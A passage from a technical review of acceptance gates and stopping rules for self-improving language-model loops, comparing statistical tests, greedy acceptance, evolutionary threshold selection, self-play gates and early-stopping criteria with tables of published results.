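Shawn compared PACE with greedy acceptance and a fixed-size paired test on 40 held-out mathematics problems, using small Qwen models that rewrote their own prompts. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, and removing it produced a large gain. The table shows averages over five runs, with each accepted rewrite classified by its effect on 120 fresh problems. For these models, the fixed-size test did as well as PACE.

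| Model size and rule | Acceptances per run | Not an improvement | Final gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, greedy | 3.4 | 42% | 57 |
| 1.5 billion, PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 57 |
| 3 billion, greedy | 3.0 | 30% | 54 |
| 3 billion, PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 74 |

The 20-point difference for the larger model was within the noise, because the greedy runs varied so much. PACE also scored about 18% fewer problems than greedy acceptance. When Shawn made the harmful instruction milder, greedy acceptance gained 18 points and PACE gained 14.

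In a second experiment, there was no large improvement to find and the models' answers varied randomly. Greedy acceptance made 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of them were not improvements. The smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. PACE accepted fewer than one change per run and kept accuracy close to its starting level.

Wang and colleagues compared SAGE with greedy acceptance on five benchmarks with four language models, using the same optimiser to propose edits for both gates. SAGE had a higher final score in all 20 combinations, by 8.7 points on average, and broke a smaller share of already solved tasks in 19. With DeepSeek-V4 on a mathematics benchmark, switching from greedy acceptance to SAGE cut that share from 36.5% to zero and raised the final score from 34.2 to 48.8. The comparison has no error bars, and Wang and colleagues tuned SAGE's three settings on held-out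 data, while greedy acceptance has none to tune.

By contrast, none of the rules tested in Hu and Tang's pre-registered runs reliably beat greedy acceptance. The table shows the gains, in points, on 600 fresh items when 16 items were used for selection.

| Model size and task | Greedy | McNemar at 5% | Select-then-confirm | Threshold from pilot runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, TREC | 13.7 | 6.3 | 15.8 | 12.4 |
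| 7 billion, TREC | 14.0 | 1.8 | 7.6 | 11.5 |
| 1.5 billion, Banking77 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −2.3 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 billion, GSM8K | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.1 | −4.3 |

The strict McNemar test did worst on TREC, where there was most to gain, finishing 7.4 and 12.3 points below greedy acceptance. Over eight runs with each model, it accepted two candidates with the smaller model and one with the larger. Across all four settings, select-then-confirm finished 1.6 points below greedy acceptance and the pilot-based threshold 2.1 points below. The 95% interval for the pilot-based threshold runs from 4.3 points worse to 0.1 points better, so any benefit is likely to be very small.

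Exploratory runs included a betting test that adjusted the size of its bets. With 64 items and three seeds, it gained 16.0 points on TREC with the smaller model, compared with 17.8 for greedy acceptance. With the larger model, it gained 5.9 points, compared with 15.4 for greedy acceptance.

### Why the studies disagree

The size of the available gains explains much of the disagreement. An improvement of 57 points is easy to detect with 40 problems. Hu and Tang's greedy loops gained about 14 points on TREC in two or three smaller steps per run. With 16 items, a McNemar test can't pass a measured gain below 31 points, because passing requires at least five wins and no losses. Shawn also warns against using PACE when real gains are likely to be tiny and missing one would do more harm than accepting a useless change.

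Item reuse matters too. Hu and Tang also tested the rules one decision at a time, with fresh items for each decision. The table shows the average change in accuracy per decision, in points.

| Rule | 16 fresh items | 128 fresh items |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | −0.47 | +0.50 |
| McNemar at 5% | +0.06 | +0.49 |
| PACE | +0.02 | +0.43 |
| Select-then-confirm | +0.06 | +0.55 |
| Threshold from pilot runs | +0.28 | +0.66 |
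| Always making the best choice | +1.40 | +1.61 |

With 16 fresh items, greedy acceptance did harm and every other rule avoided it. The pilot-based threshold avoided harm mainly by accepting candidates less often (8% of the time instead of 44%), and 59% of the candidates it accepted were still harmful. With 128 items, the rules differed little.

When a loop reuses its items, lock-in already makes greedy acceptance stricter, so a formal test prevents less additional harm. Lock-in may be weaker when the agent's answers vary randomly, because an incumbent that scored well by luck can score lower the next time the loop tests it. This could help explain why greedy acceptance accepted so many changes in Shawn's second experiment.

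The loops also differed in how they chose which candidate to test. Shawn's proposer wrote one edit per round, while Hu and Tang tested the best of four. If all four candidates are worthless, picking the best can raise the chance of a false acceptance from 5% to about 19%. A nominal 5% test was therefore looser than 5% in Hu and Tang's loops, but with 16 items it was still too strict to detect most of the gains.

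A method can also have a high rate of false acceptances and still do well on final accuracy. Shawn counts an accepted change as false if it didn't raise accuracy on the fresh problems, which includes changes that had no effect. That is why greedy acceptance with the 1.5-billion-parameter model could have 42% false acceptances and still match PACE's final gain.

These differences don't fully explain SAGE's advantage. About 6.2 of its 8.7 points came from comparing results task by task, before Wang and colleagues added the statistical test. SAGE helped most on benchmarks where greedy acceptance had broken many solved tasks, so it may be most useful when an edit can easily damage existing skills.

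### How many items a gate needs

For tasks marked right or wrong, the number of items needed depends on *q*, the share of items that only one of the two versions gets right. Hu and Tang give the variance per item as *v* = *q* − Δ², where Δ is the true gain, so the standard error of the measured gain over *n* items is √(*v*/*n*). In their runs, *v* was between about 0.03 and 0.2. At 0.2, the standard error is 11 points with 16 items and 4.5 points with 100.

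To detect a gain reliably, the standard error must be well below the gain itself. For a one-sided 5% test that accepts a real gain of size Δ 80% of the time, the normal approximation gives

*n* ≈ 6.2 × *v*/Δ².

The figures in the table apply when the items are fresh and the loop did not use them to choose the candidate. In the last column, 20 candidates share a total error allowance of 5%.

| True gain | Standard error equals the gain (*q* = 20%) | 5% test, *q* = 10% | 5% test, *q* = 20% | 20 candidates share the 5%, *q* = 20% |
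|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 500 items | 1,540 | 3,090 | 6,640 |
| 5 points | 80 | 240 | 490 | 1,050 |
| 10 points | 20 | 60 | 120 | 250 |

A held-out set of 100 tasks is therefore nearly large enough to detect gains of 10 points but far too small for gains of 2. Guarding against false acceptances across 20 candidates instead of one roughly doubles the number of tasks needed. The exact McNemar test needs slightly more tasks than the table shows when the two versions' results differ on only a few.

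PACE's standard bet works poorly for small gains, even with plenty of items. Betting half the wealth makes it grow in the long run only if the candidate wins more than 63% of the differing items. When 20% of items differ, a candidate with a true gain of 2 points wins only 55% of them, so the wealth tends to shrink, and its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most about 16%. Betting a tenth of the wealth would suit this candidate better, but the test would still need about 3,000 items on average.

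More attempts per task can also help. Zhang and colleagues estimate that reducing the attempts per task from eight to four would raise the standard deviation of a difference from about 1.2 points to between 1.6 and 1.7. Twelve attempts would lower it to just under 1 point but cost 50% more. The incumbent also needs fresh attempts. In their screening step, comparing candidates with the incumbent's old results would have reversed 22 of 60 decisions, partly because tasks chosen because they had failed tend to go better on a second try.

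A small trial can show how many attempts are needed. In *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026), an earlier test used eight random seeds per task, and almost all the variation in the measured differences was noise from the seeds. The next test used 48 seeds per task. The researchers fixed the tasks, seeds, test statistic and significance level in a plan before the first episode, and calculated the result only once, after the last episode.

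## Gates in hill-climbing and evolutionary search

Greedy acceptance is much older than language-model loops. Researchers in evolutionary computation, which builds search methods from mutation and selection, have proved results about how a hill-climber behaves when its scores are noisy. These results are relevant to whether a gate should rescore the incumbent for each comparison and whether a candidate should have to beat it by a margin.

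### A hill-climber with a noisy score

Qian, Yu and Zhou (2013), in *Analyzing Evolutionary Optimization in Noisy Environments*, studied OneMax, a simple problem in which a solution is a string of *n* bits and its score is the number of ones. In each round, the search flips each bit with probability 1/*n* and keeps the new string if it scores at least as high as the old one. Without noise, finding the best string takes about *n* log *n* rounds on average. To add noise, they had the evaluator sometimes score a copy of the string with one random bit flipped, which makes the score off by one.

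They then worked out how often this error can occur before the average running time grows faster than any fixed power of *n*.

| Acceptance rule | Error probability the search tolerates |
|---|---|
| Score each string once and keep that score | Close to 1 |
| Score the incumbent again at every comparison | About log(*n*)/*n* |
| Score again, and require a gain of at least 1 | At least 18% |
| Score again, and require a gain of at least 2 | Close to 1, if some noise is present |
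| Score again, always accept gains above 1, and accept a gain of 1 with probability 1/(5*n*) | Any |

Rescoring the incumbent is the worst option in the table, although it seems careful, because almost every change near the optimum is harmful. Suppose a string has 99 ones out of 100 and 10% of scores are wrong. Each rescoring gives the incumbent another chance to be wrongly scored 98, which a child with 98 ones can match. In this example, the search accepts a single harmful flip about nine times as often as it finds the one helpful flip.

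The required gain in the lower rows is *threshold selection*, the evolutionary name for a moving pass mark with a margin. A threshold of 2 is safe on OneMax, because two scores that are each off by one can't make a worse string look better by 2. But most real gains are only 1, so they pass only when noise inflates them. Without noise, a string with a single wrong bit could never be completed. A margin larger than the available gains therefore stops the search. Qian and colleagues' last rule avoids this by occasionally accepting a small gain, but their bound on its running time is of order *n*⁸, so the proof gives little assurance about speed.

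On a second standard problem, LeadingOnes, the score counts the ones before the first zero, and a single flipped bit can lower it from 90 to 5. Antipov and Doerr (2024), in *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It*, proved that a search that flips one bit at a time and never scores the incumbent again needs at most about

(1 + *q*)*n*²/(1 − *q*)²

rounds on average, where *q* is the probability of an error. At 10% noise, this is only 36% more than the same bound without noise. If the search scores the incumbent again every time, the running time stays manageable only while *q* is of order log(*n*)/*n*² or less.

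The proof shows that, in any round, the search picks up an incumbent with a wrong recorded score with probability at most 2*q*/*n*. Once it has one, it escapes with probability at least (1 − *q*)/*n* per round, for example by producing a child whose true score is as good as the incumbent's recorded score. An inflated score therefore usually delays the search rather than stopping it permanently.

Earlier work on evolution strategies, which optimise lists of real numbers, had found a similar benefit. Arnold and Beyer, in *Local Performance of the (1 + 1)-ES in a Noisy Environment*, analysed a search with one parent and one child on a smooth bowl-shaped function. When the parent was not rescored, it tended to be overvalued, so fewer children replaced it, but the search performed better. Markon, Arnold and colleagues (2001), in *Thresholding*, took up the idea for a simplified elevator-control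 problem, where an overvalued parent can keep out worse children whose scores are inflated. A threshold deliberately makes the parent harder to replace, by an amount the designer can choose. Beielstein and Markon (2002), in *Threshold Selection, Hypothesis Tests, and DOE Methods*, treated the threshold as a hypothesis test, much as the statistical gates for language-model loops do.

These results support the suspicion that lock-in, where a lucky incumbent blocks its successors, can be useful when most proposals are harmful. They don't show that a prompt optimiser should never remeasure its incumbent. Most scores in the two bit-string problems are exactly right, and a single good child can correct a wrong score. But nearly every score in the instruction-rewriting loop with 100 tasks is off by a few points, which may be more than any single rewrite can gain.

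In the proofs, the harm comes from replacing one noisy score with another. Running the incumbent several more times and averaging all the results steadily improves the estimate, so there is less reason to avoid new measurements.

### What a strict gate keeps out

The hill-climber on OneMax accepts ties, but many language-model loops reject them. Yang and colleagues reject ties in SKILLOPT, their optimiser for an agent's skill document, so that the document never changes without a measured gain. The drawback is that the loop can't take neutral steps.

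Suppose an agent fails a task because of two separate faults, and the checker gives credit only when both are gone. If each proposal has a 10% chance of repairing each fault and does no other harm, a loop that rejects ties has to wait for a single proposal that repairs both, which takes 100 proposals on average. A loop that accepts ties can repair one fault at a time and needs about 15.

Accepting ties also lets in more useless changes. If a candidate is only as good as the incumbent and the two differ on 20 tasks, a gate that requires more wins than losses accepts it about 41% of the time, while one that also accepts ties does so about 59% of the time. Accepting ties is a better trade-off when the checker is pass/fail and the scores are steady than when the scores are noisy.

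Some improvements need a temporary setback. Ma, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *SkillNEO*, argue that this is common for agent skills, because a skill's instructions, scripts and reference files depend on each other. A repair to one file can lower the score until another file catches up. Their system therefore separates the version to use from the versions to develop further. For each task, it repeats these steps for up to five generations:

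1. Write six edited versions of the current parents and run each once.
2. Run the best three twice more, and run the version in use three times.
3. Put the best child into use if its average is higher and it passes any further checks.
4. Make the three children from step 2 the next parents, whether or not any of them passed.

This is *non-elitist* search, in which the best version so far can lose its place among the parents. An *elitist* search always keeps it. In SkillNEO, the gate in step 3 protects the version in use, so the search can safely move to lower-scoring versions. After a failed comparison, the system can also return to earlier versions as parents under certain conditions.

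Using only GPT-5.4 Mini, the system raised the average score on 86 professional tasks from 49.1% to 66.4%. It changed the skills for 41 tasks. In new runs of those tasks, 29 improved, 12 stayed the same and none got worse.

In the search records, Ma and colleagues counted 163 versions that scored below the one in use and still received further edits. Of these, 45 had a descendant that later went into use, and for 18 of the 45 the first such descendant was at least two edits away. In a task on detecting gravitational waves, one version scored zero although it passed eight of nine checks in every run. Its child put a frequency setting next to the step that needed it and passed all nine. A rule that requires every child to beat the version in use would have discarded the parent.

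The counts don't prove that non-elitist search is better. An elitist search might have found other routes to equally good skills, and Ma and colleagues did not compare the two on equal budgets. They also tested the final skills on the same task instances the search had used. The gravitational-wave case also suggests the simpler remedy of a search score that gives credit for each passed check, which would have shown the progress that the all-or-nothing score hid.

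The gate in step 3 is also weak for a single task with a pass-or-fail result. If a child and the version in use each succeed half the time, the child scores higher over three runs each about 34% of the time, and picking the best of several children raises that chance. Ma and colleagues' stricter setting helps by also requiring the child to beat the average over all saved runs of the version in use and the average over all saved runs of the original.

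Non-elitist search can behave much like elitist search. *Already Moderate Population Sizes Provably Yield Strong Robustness to Noise* (2024) proves the same noise results for an elitist search, which always keeps the parent as a candidate, and a non-elitist one, which chooses only among the children. With enough children, at least one is likely to be an exact copy of the parent. If each bit flips with probability 1/*n*, about 37% of children are copies, so ten children include at least one copy about 99% of the time. SkillNEO lacks this protection because it removes duplicates and every child contains an edit.

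Accepting a worse solution matters most on problems designed to mislead a hill-climber. Qian and colleagues also studied a problem called Trap, where the score rises with the number of zeros, except that the string of all ones scores highest. Noise shortens the search because false acceptances move it towards all ones, against the score. This shows that a false acceptance can sometimes help the later search, but it is not an argument for noisy scoring, because Trap is extremely hard without noise, with an average running time of order *nⁿ*.

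### Where a gate can stand in a population

A strict gate also reduces diversity, because a hill-climber keeps only one version and discards every alternative. A population-based search keeps several versions, so its designer has to decide which step the gate should control.

*Entry to the population.* A gate can also control which candidates the search keeps. In their review of related systems, Ma and colleagues describe EvoSkill, which admits a new version to a full population only if it scores higher than the weakest member. The weakest member's score can be far below the best, so the population can keep a promising second approach. This threshold still rises as the population improves, and a partial repair that scores very low is never admitted.

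A gate on the choice of parents determines which versions are developed further. MetaSkill-Evolve, another system in the review, keeps failed revisions as inspiration but lets a version become a parent only if it improved on its own parent. SkillNEO does not require this improvement, but it still ranks the children and chooses three. GEPA chooses parents by their scores on single examples, so it can keep a version that does well on some examples but has a poor average.

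In hill-climbing and evolutionary search, a gate decides whether the version the search selects replaces the one in use, but does not affect what the search explores.

The held-out score usually works best as a gate on the search's output. It then tests only one finalist, and the held-out tasks stay unused until that point, as AIRA2's validation data do. If the score instead gates entry to the population, it tests every candidate, so false acceptances build up and later candidates may descend from them.

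Separating parent selection from the output gate works only if their scores come from different tasks. SkillNEO uses one task's reward both to choose parents and to choose the version in use, so its output gate can block a bad replacement but can't detect a skill that works only on that task instance.

In some evolutionary methods, a gate acts even earlier. In *Threshold-Based Selection for Continuous Optimization*, Khalili (2026) tests each member of the population before creating a replacement for it. Members that pass stay unchanged and need no new evaluation. In a typical round, the method replaced only two of 30 members. Such a gate saves computing time, but it doesn't check the quality of the replacements.

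### Comparing two versions instead of scoring each

A gate only has to accept or reject a candidate, so it can use a direct comparison instead of a numerical score. In *Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) show a language model a task and the outputs of the incumbent and the candidate, and ask which output is better. They repeat this for three training examples and accept the candidate if it wins at least as many comparisons as the incumbent. This could help where people can recognise a better answer but can't easily write a scoring rule.

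Liu and colleagues put the judge into GEPA and tested six variants with five agent configurations on four tasks. Four of the variants still used validation scores to choose parents. In one of these, *Adaptive Focus*, another model selected every ten rounds whether the judge assessed accuracy, reasoning or overall quality.

The last two variants choose parents by Elo ratings, which chess players use to rank opponents. Every version starts at 1600. A candidate with rating *R* has an expected result against an opponent with rating *R*′ of

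1 / (1 + 10^((*R*′ − *R*)/400)).

The candidate is compared with its parent and three random members of the population. After each comparison, its rating changes in proportion to the difference between the actual and expected result. Versions with higher ratings are more likely to become parents. *Soft Elo* changes the ratings less when the agent was less confident in its previous answer.

The table compares each variant with ordinary GEPA over the 20 combinations of agent and task.

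| Variant | Parents chosen by | Better than GEPA | Equal | Average difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge sees outputs only | Validation score | 11 | 1 | +0.2 |
| With unscored examples | Validation score | 8 | 0 | −1.2 |
| With scored examples | Validation score | 13 | 1 | +3.1 |
| Adaptive Focus | Validation score | 17 | 0 | +3.2 |
| Plain Elo | Judge's ratings | 11 | 2 | +0.7 |
| Soft Elo | Judge's ratings | 12 | 1 | +0.6 |

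Liu and colleagues' main result is that the best variant matched or beat GEPA in all 20 combinations. That comparison picks the highest of six test scores after the fact, so chance inflates the judge's result. In the fairer comparison of single variants, Adaptive Focus did well, while most of the others were close to ordinary GEPA on average. Individual results are also noisy. In one test of Soft Elo, three runs with the same settings scored 57.9%, 74.4% and 59.4%.

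Part of any advantage the pairwise gate has may come from being looser. The ordinary gate requires a strictly higher score, and two versions often tie on a few right-or-wrong examples. A judge that has to name a winner breaks those ties. If it chose at random, a candidate would pass half the time. The pairwise gate therefore filters only lightly, and the loop relies on later steps to remove bad candidates.

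Those later steps still used labelled data. Even for the variants they call fully reward-free, Liu and colleagues reported the test score of the version with the best validation score. The experiments show that a judge can replace the score during the search, but they don't remove the need for a measured score when choosing the final version.

In eight of ten settings in a further test on programs, a gate that asked the judge to compare programs did better than having it score each one separately. There was one tie, and the two methods also chose parents differently. When Liu and colleagues added the comparison gate to a search that still used the full numerical score to choose parents, the combined search had the best result in all four circle-packing settings. On the other programs, it did about the same as the ordinary search or slightly worse, apart from a very small gain in one setting.

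### Gates in self-play

Game-playing programs allow another kind of pairwise comparison, because two versions can play each other. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned Go from games against itself. Each new neural network played 400 games against the current best, and replaced it in generating training games only if it won more than 55% of them. A network of equal strength would pass about one time in 50.

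DeepMind's next program, AlphaZero, dropped this gate. It trained one network continuously and always used the latest version to produce games. KataGo, an open-source Go program, kept a gate but made it much easier to pass, requiring at least 100 wins in 200 test games. This gate mainly blocks networks that are clearly weaker. A network of equal strength passes slightly more than half the time, while one that wins only 45% of games passes about 9% of the time.

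Self-play can manage with a weak gate because errors are easier to undo than in a loop that edits instructions, where a bad accepted edit can stay for the rest of the run. Self-play training continues from the newest network whether or not it passes, so a rejection doesn't discard what the network has learned, and a slightly worse network can improve with the next batch of games. Each comparison can also use new games, so there is no fixed set of held-out tasks to overfit. AlphaZero's success shows that a gate is not always necessary, but it is weak evidence for removing one from a prompt optimiser.

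### What happens when researchers remove the gate

The most direct evidence of a gate's value comes from running the same loop with and without it. *GRASP* reports such tests for an agent that works with electronic health records. The agent uses a small library of written skills, and a language model proposes changes to the library after each batch of tasks.

The gate runs each proposal and the current library on 36 earlier development tasks, 18 that the agent had solved and 18 that it had failed. A proposal must fix more tasks than it breaks, and it must not fail more of the previously solved tasks than the current library does. Suppose the current library solves four of the previously failed tasks and fails two of the previously solved ones. A proposal that solves eight and fails two would pass, but one that solves ten and fails three would not, even though it solves more tasks overall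 (25 rather than 24).

With the open model gpt-oss-120b, the full system raised test accuracy from 40.6% to 88.8%. The table shows the results of changing one part.

| Version of the loop | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full system, four proposals per batch | 88.8% |
| No limit on newly broken tasks | 81.8% |
| Test on previously failed tasks only | 80.2% |
| Choose an edit by the writer's preference, ignoring test scores | 70.8% |
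| Choose an edit at random, ignoring test scores | 67.2% |
| No gate, four proposals | 63.5% |
| No gate, one proposal | 40.1% |

Removing the gate eliminated about half the gain with four proposals and all of it with one proposal. The two versions that ignored the test scores still ran all the tests, so extra computation doesn't explain the difference.

The full system also ranks the proposals that pass the gate, so the runs with one proposal, where there is nothing to rank, isolate the gate's effect. In those runs, adding the gate raised accuracy from 40.1% to 73.4%. Using four proposals and ranking them by score raised it further to 88.8%. The gate therefore seems to account for most of the benefit, but this estimate is rough because accuracy in the gated runs with one proposal had a standard deviation of 23 points.

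The researchers then added the same gate to five other methods that let an agent learn from experience. They measured accuracy on new tasks of familiar types and on tasks of types absent from training.

| Method, one proposal at a time | Familiar types: no gate | With gate | New types: no gate | With gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential memory | 41.2% | 45.6% | 16.7% | 17.3% |
| Batch memory | 34.4% | 49.4% | 13.0% | 13.7% |
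| ExpeL | 49.1% | 52.2% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| SkillX | 53.1% | 57.5% | 21.3% | 20.0% |
| Evo-MedAgent | 67.8% | 69.4% | 31.3% | 30.7% |
| GRASP | 40.1% | 73.4% | 27.2% | 50.9% |

All five improved on familiar types, though several gains were small compared with the variation between runs. On new types, their average change was −0.1 points. This is expected from a gate that tests familiar tasks, because it can reject edits that harm those tasks but cannot detect harm to others.

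*GRASP* attributes its gains on new types to a small library that the proposer can revise and prune. Restricting the proposer to additions lowered test accuracy on familiar types by 8.6 points. But ExpeL can also edit and remove rules in its short list, and the gate produced no gain for it on new types. How the proposer writes and groups its edits probably matters too, because a gate can only choose from the edits the proposer offers.

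The gate also used most of the system's training compute, because testing proposals took 411 agent runs per batch. All these comparisons used one benchmark and one model, so the size of the benefit may differ on others.

The evidence from SKILLOPT is less direct. Its strict gate accepted between one and four edits per run across six benchmarks, and on two of these, runs with a single accepted edit gained 29 and 39 points on separate test data. Yang and colleagues take the small number of accepted edits as evidence that the gate has a real effect. But as with AIDE², a low pass rate is weak evidence, and their component tests did not include a loop without the gate.

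They did remove the rejected-edit buffer, which shows the proposer what failed earlier in the same pass through the data.

| Benchmark | With the buffer | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered by web search | 87.1% | 85.5% |
| Spreadsheet tasks | 77.5% | 72.9% |
| Research-level mathematics | 61.3% | 58.9% |

The buffer helped on all three, so rejected candidates can be useful even though the loop never adopts them. The differences are modest, given that changing only the number of training tasks per step moved the mathematics score between 53.2% and 62.9%. The buffer also records how far each rejected edit lowered the held-out score, so it leaks more information about the held-out data than a yes-or-no log would.

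### When each use fits

The right use of a validation score depends mainly on how easily the loop can recover from accepting a bad step and how much it loses by rejecting a useful one.

| Situation | Use of the held-out score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One final choice among equally well-tested candidates | Select the highest, then measure it on an audit set | The top scorer is usually the best bet, but its score is too high |
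| The output must reach a known level of quality | Fixed pass mark on the finalist | Extra points above the mark don't affect the decision |
| Most edits are harmful, and accepted edits stay | Gate every edit, with a limit on newly broken tasks | Damage can build up over many rounds |
| Gains need several linked edits | Gate the output only, and choose parents by search score | A gate on every step would discard partial repairs |
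| Real gains are small compared with the noise | Measure more before adding a wide margin | A margin larger than the gains stops progress |
| No reliable numerical score exists during the search | Pairwise judge during the search, with a labelled check at the end | The judge may share the proposer's blind spots |
| New comparisons are cheap and errors are easy to undo, as in self-play | Light gate or none | A strict gate adds delay and prevents little lasting harm |

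## Using the score to decide when to stop

A loop with a fixed pass mark can stop as soon as it accepts a candidate, in which case the held-out score also determines how long the run lasts. Designers use four rules for ending a run, which the table applies to the instruction-rewriting loop with 100 held-out tasks.

| Rule | The run ends | Version usually returned |
|---|---|---|
| Target | when a version scores at least 80% | The version that reached the target |
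| No improvement | after five rounds without a new best score | The best-scoring version |
| Noise level | when no possible instruction could plausibly beat the best one by more than 4.6 points, the standard error | The best-scoring version |
| Fixed budget | after 50 rounds | The last version or the best-scoring one |

All four end the whole run, unlike PACE's betting test, which only ends the testing of one candidate.

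Which version the loop returns matters as much as the stopping rule. A loop that runs for 50 rounds and then returns the version with the highest validation score has selected by that score, regardless of why it stopped, so the score will tend to be too high. Returning the last version, or one picked by search score, avoids this.

With a fixed budget, the scores don't affect when the run ends, so the stopping rule adds no bias of its own. A fixed budget is also the most common stopping rule in Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to past scores and uses it to choose what to try next. *Deterministic Global Optimization of the Acquisition Function in Bayesian Optimization* (2025) calls a fixed budget practical but notes that it doesn't guarantee reaching an optimum. This rule can also waste money on rounds that no longer help.

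### When the score stops improving

The no-improvement rule comes from neural-network training, where it is called *early stopping*. As training continues, a network's error on the training examples keeps falling, but its error on new examples eventually rises. The simplest version of the rule is to check the error on a validation set every few epochs (passes through the training data), stop at the first rise and return the weights from the previous check.

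Prechelt (1998), in *Automatic Early Stopping Using Cross Validation*, credits early stopping to earlier work and studies how to apply it when the validation error repeatedly rises and falls. In one of his runs, the error had 16 local minima, the lowest at epoch 205, before serious overfitting began at about epoch 400. Training until epoch 400, instead of stopping soon after the first deep dip at epoch 45, took about seven times as long and lowered the validation error by 1.1%.

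He compared 14 rules in 1,296 training runs on 12 problems. Some rules stopped training when the validation error was a set percentage above its lowest value so far. Others stopped when the validation error had risen at several checks in a row, made every five epochs. A third group took into account how fast the training error was still falling. The table shows three of the rules, with time and test error relative to the second one.

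| Stop when the validation error | Training time | Test error | Runs in which no other rule found a lower validation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| has risen twice in a row | 0.77 | 1.024 | 59% |
| is more than 2% above its lowest value | 1.00 | 1.000 | 72% |
| has risen eight times in a row | 3.26 | 0.988 | 76% |

Waiting longer to stop lowered the test error by about 4% but made training take about four times as long. Prechelt's *Early Stopping*, a later guide based on the same runs, recommends a fast rule unless such a small improvement is worth the extra time.

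All 14 rules returned the weights with the lowest validation error, so early stopping also selects by score. This selection usually does little harm in network training because neighbouring versions of the network are nearly the same and share most of their validation error. Rewrites of an instruction can differ much more from one another.

Some later work on early stopping tries to avoid using held-out data. *Early Stopping without a Validation Set* (2017) bases the decision on statistics of the gradients, which training uses to adjust the weights. Software libraries have also made early stopping routine. Deeplearning4j's *Early Stopping* documentation lists reaching a target and going a set number of epochs without improvement as separate conditions. An older version of the page describes keeping the model with the best "test set" performance, which makes that set a validation set.

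The number of rounds to wait, often called the *patience*, is hard to choose for a loop that makes occasional large improvements. Suppose one round in five produces an accepted improvement. The chance that three rounds in a row produce none is then 51%, so a patience of three would often end a run that was still making progress. With a patience of ten, the chance falls to 11%. Lock-in makes the problem worse, because when the incumbent has a lucky score, the loop can reject better candidates until it reaches the patience limit and stops.

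### When the remaining gain is smaller than the noise

Makarova, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Termination for Hyperparameter Optimization*, offer a way to avoid choosing a patience. They study the search for a model's hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate that someone has to fix before training. Their argument starts from a simple bound. If every validation error is within ε of the true error, and the chosen setting's validation error is within *r* of the lowest possible, then its true error is within

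2ε + *r*

of the best possible. If ε is 2 points and *r* is 1 point, the bound is 5 points. Searching until *r* reaches zero only reduces it to 4.

Neither quantity is known, so the method estimates both. The search's statistical model gives a range of plausible errors for every setting, including untried ones. Makarova and colleagues take the lowest upper limit among the settings already tried and subtract the lowest lower limit anywhere. The result is the largest plausible remaining gain. They stop when it falls below the standard deviation of the best setting's cross-validation score, which they estimate as

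*s* × √(1/*k* + *n*₁/*n*₂).

Here *k* is the number of parts they divide the data into, *s* is the standard deviation of the scores across those parts, *n*₁ is the size of the part held back each time and *n*₂ is the size of the rest. With ten parts, this is about 0.46 × *s*.

The tests covered 19 small datasets and two kinds of model, and compared the rule with a full search of 200 rounds. The table compares the rule with stopping after a fixed number of rounds without improvement. The looser version of the rule uses about 0.71 instead of 0.46.

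| Stopping rule | Random forest: time saved | Test error added | XGBoost: time saved | Test error added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No improvement for 10 rounds | 84% | 3.1% | 84% | 5.1% |
| No improvement for 30 rounds | 69% | 2.2% | 67% | 2.6% |
| No improvement for 50 rounds | 50% | 1.5% | 50% | 2.1% |
| Noise level | 32% | 0.4% | 14% | 0.3% |
| Noise level, looser version | 58% | 1.3% | 22% | 0.6% |

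For random forests, the looser version saved more time than a patience of 50 and lost slightly less accuracy. For XGBoost, the noise-level rules lost less accuracy but saved much less time, which makes them more cautious but doesn't show that they make a better trade-off.

The method still returns the setting with the best validation score. It can end a search that has become pointless, but it doesn't correct that setting's score. Schneider and colleagues later tested whether it prevents tuning from making the true result worse. Among runs where tuning had caused some loss, early stopping reduced the relative loss by about a quarter, which they describe as a small effect. They tested it only with five-part cross-validation, where such losses were already mild. They also point out that no unbiased estimate exists for the variance of a cross-validation score, so the threshold is uncertain.

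Two later papers change what the stopping rule is meant to achieve. Xie, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization*, argue that rules like Makarova's often allow too many evaluations. Their rule stops when no untried setting has an expected improvement greater than its cost, much like the threshold that Kalayci and colleagues use for language-model responses. But it treats each observed score as exact, so it doesn't protect against lucky scores. Wang, Wang and Wei (2026), in *Regret-Based $(\epsilon,\delta)$-optimal Stopping Criteria for Bayesian Optimization*, call Makarova's rule a heuristic without theoretical guarantees. Their own rule guarantees, under its assumptions, that the setting tried in the final round is within a chosen distance of the optimum with a chosen probability. This guarantee does not extend to the setting with the best score.

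An instruction-rewriting loop can use the idea but not the calculation, because it has no comparable model of every instruction it might write. Makarova's rule concerns the whole remaining distance to the optimum, so the loop shouldn't stop just because the next edit is likely to gain less than the standard error. Five edits worth 2 points each would add 10 points.

### The first score over a target

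A loop that stops at the first score that reaches a target tends to stop on a lucky score. Suppose the true accuracy of the loop's versions rises by exactly one point per round, starting at 71% in the first. Each version is scored on a fresh sample of 100 held-out tasks, and the run ends when one scores at least 80%. Every round before true accuracy reaches 80% is another chance for a lucky score to end the run too early, while an unlucky score only delays the stop by a round.

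Under the normal approximation, runs end with an average score of 82.1% and an average true accuracy of 76.5%. The score is therefore 5.6 points too high on average, even though the loop never compared versions or returned to an earlier one. In 87% of runs, the returned version's true accuracy is below the target.

A confirming run of the returned version on fresh tasks after the loop stops corrects this, because the new score is right on average. It will average 76.5%, which shows that the loop stopped too early. The loop can also use the confirming run as a second stopping condition, ending only if the version also scores at least 80% on 400 fresh tasks.

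| Rule for ending the run | Average score at the end | Average true accuracy | Runs that end below 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on 100 tasks | 82.1% | 76.5% | 87% |
| 80% on 400 tasks | 81.4% | 79.3% | 53% |
| 80% on 100 tasks, then 80% on 400 fresh ones | 81.9% on the 400 | 80.6% | 23% |

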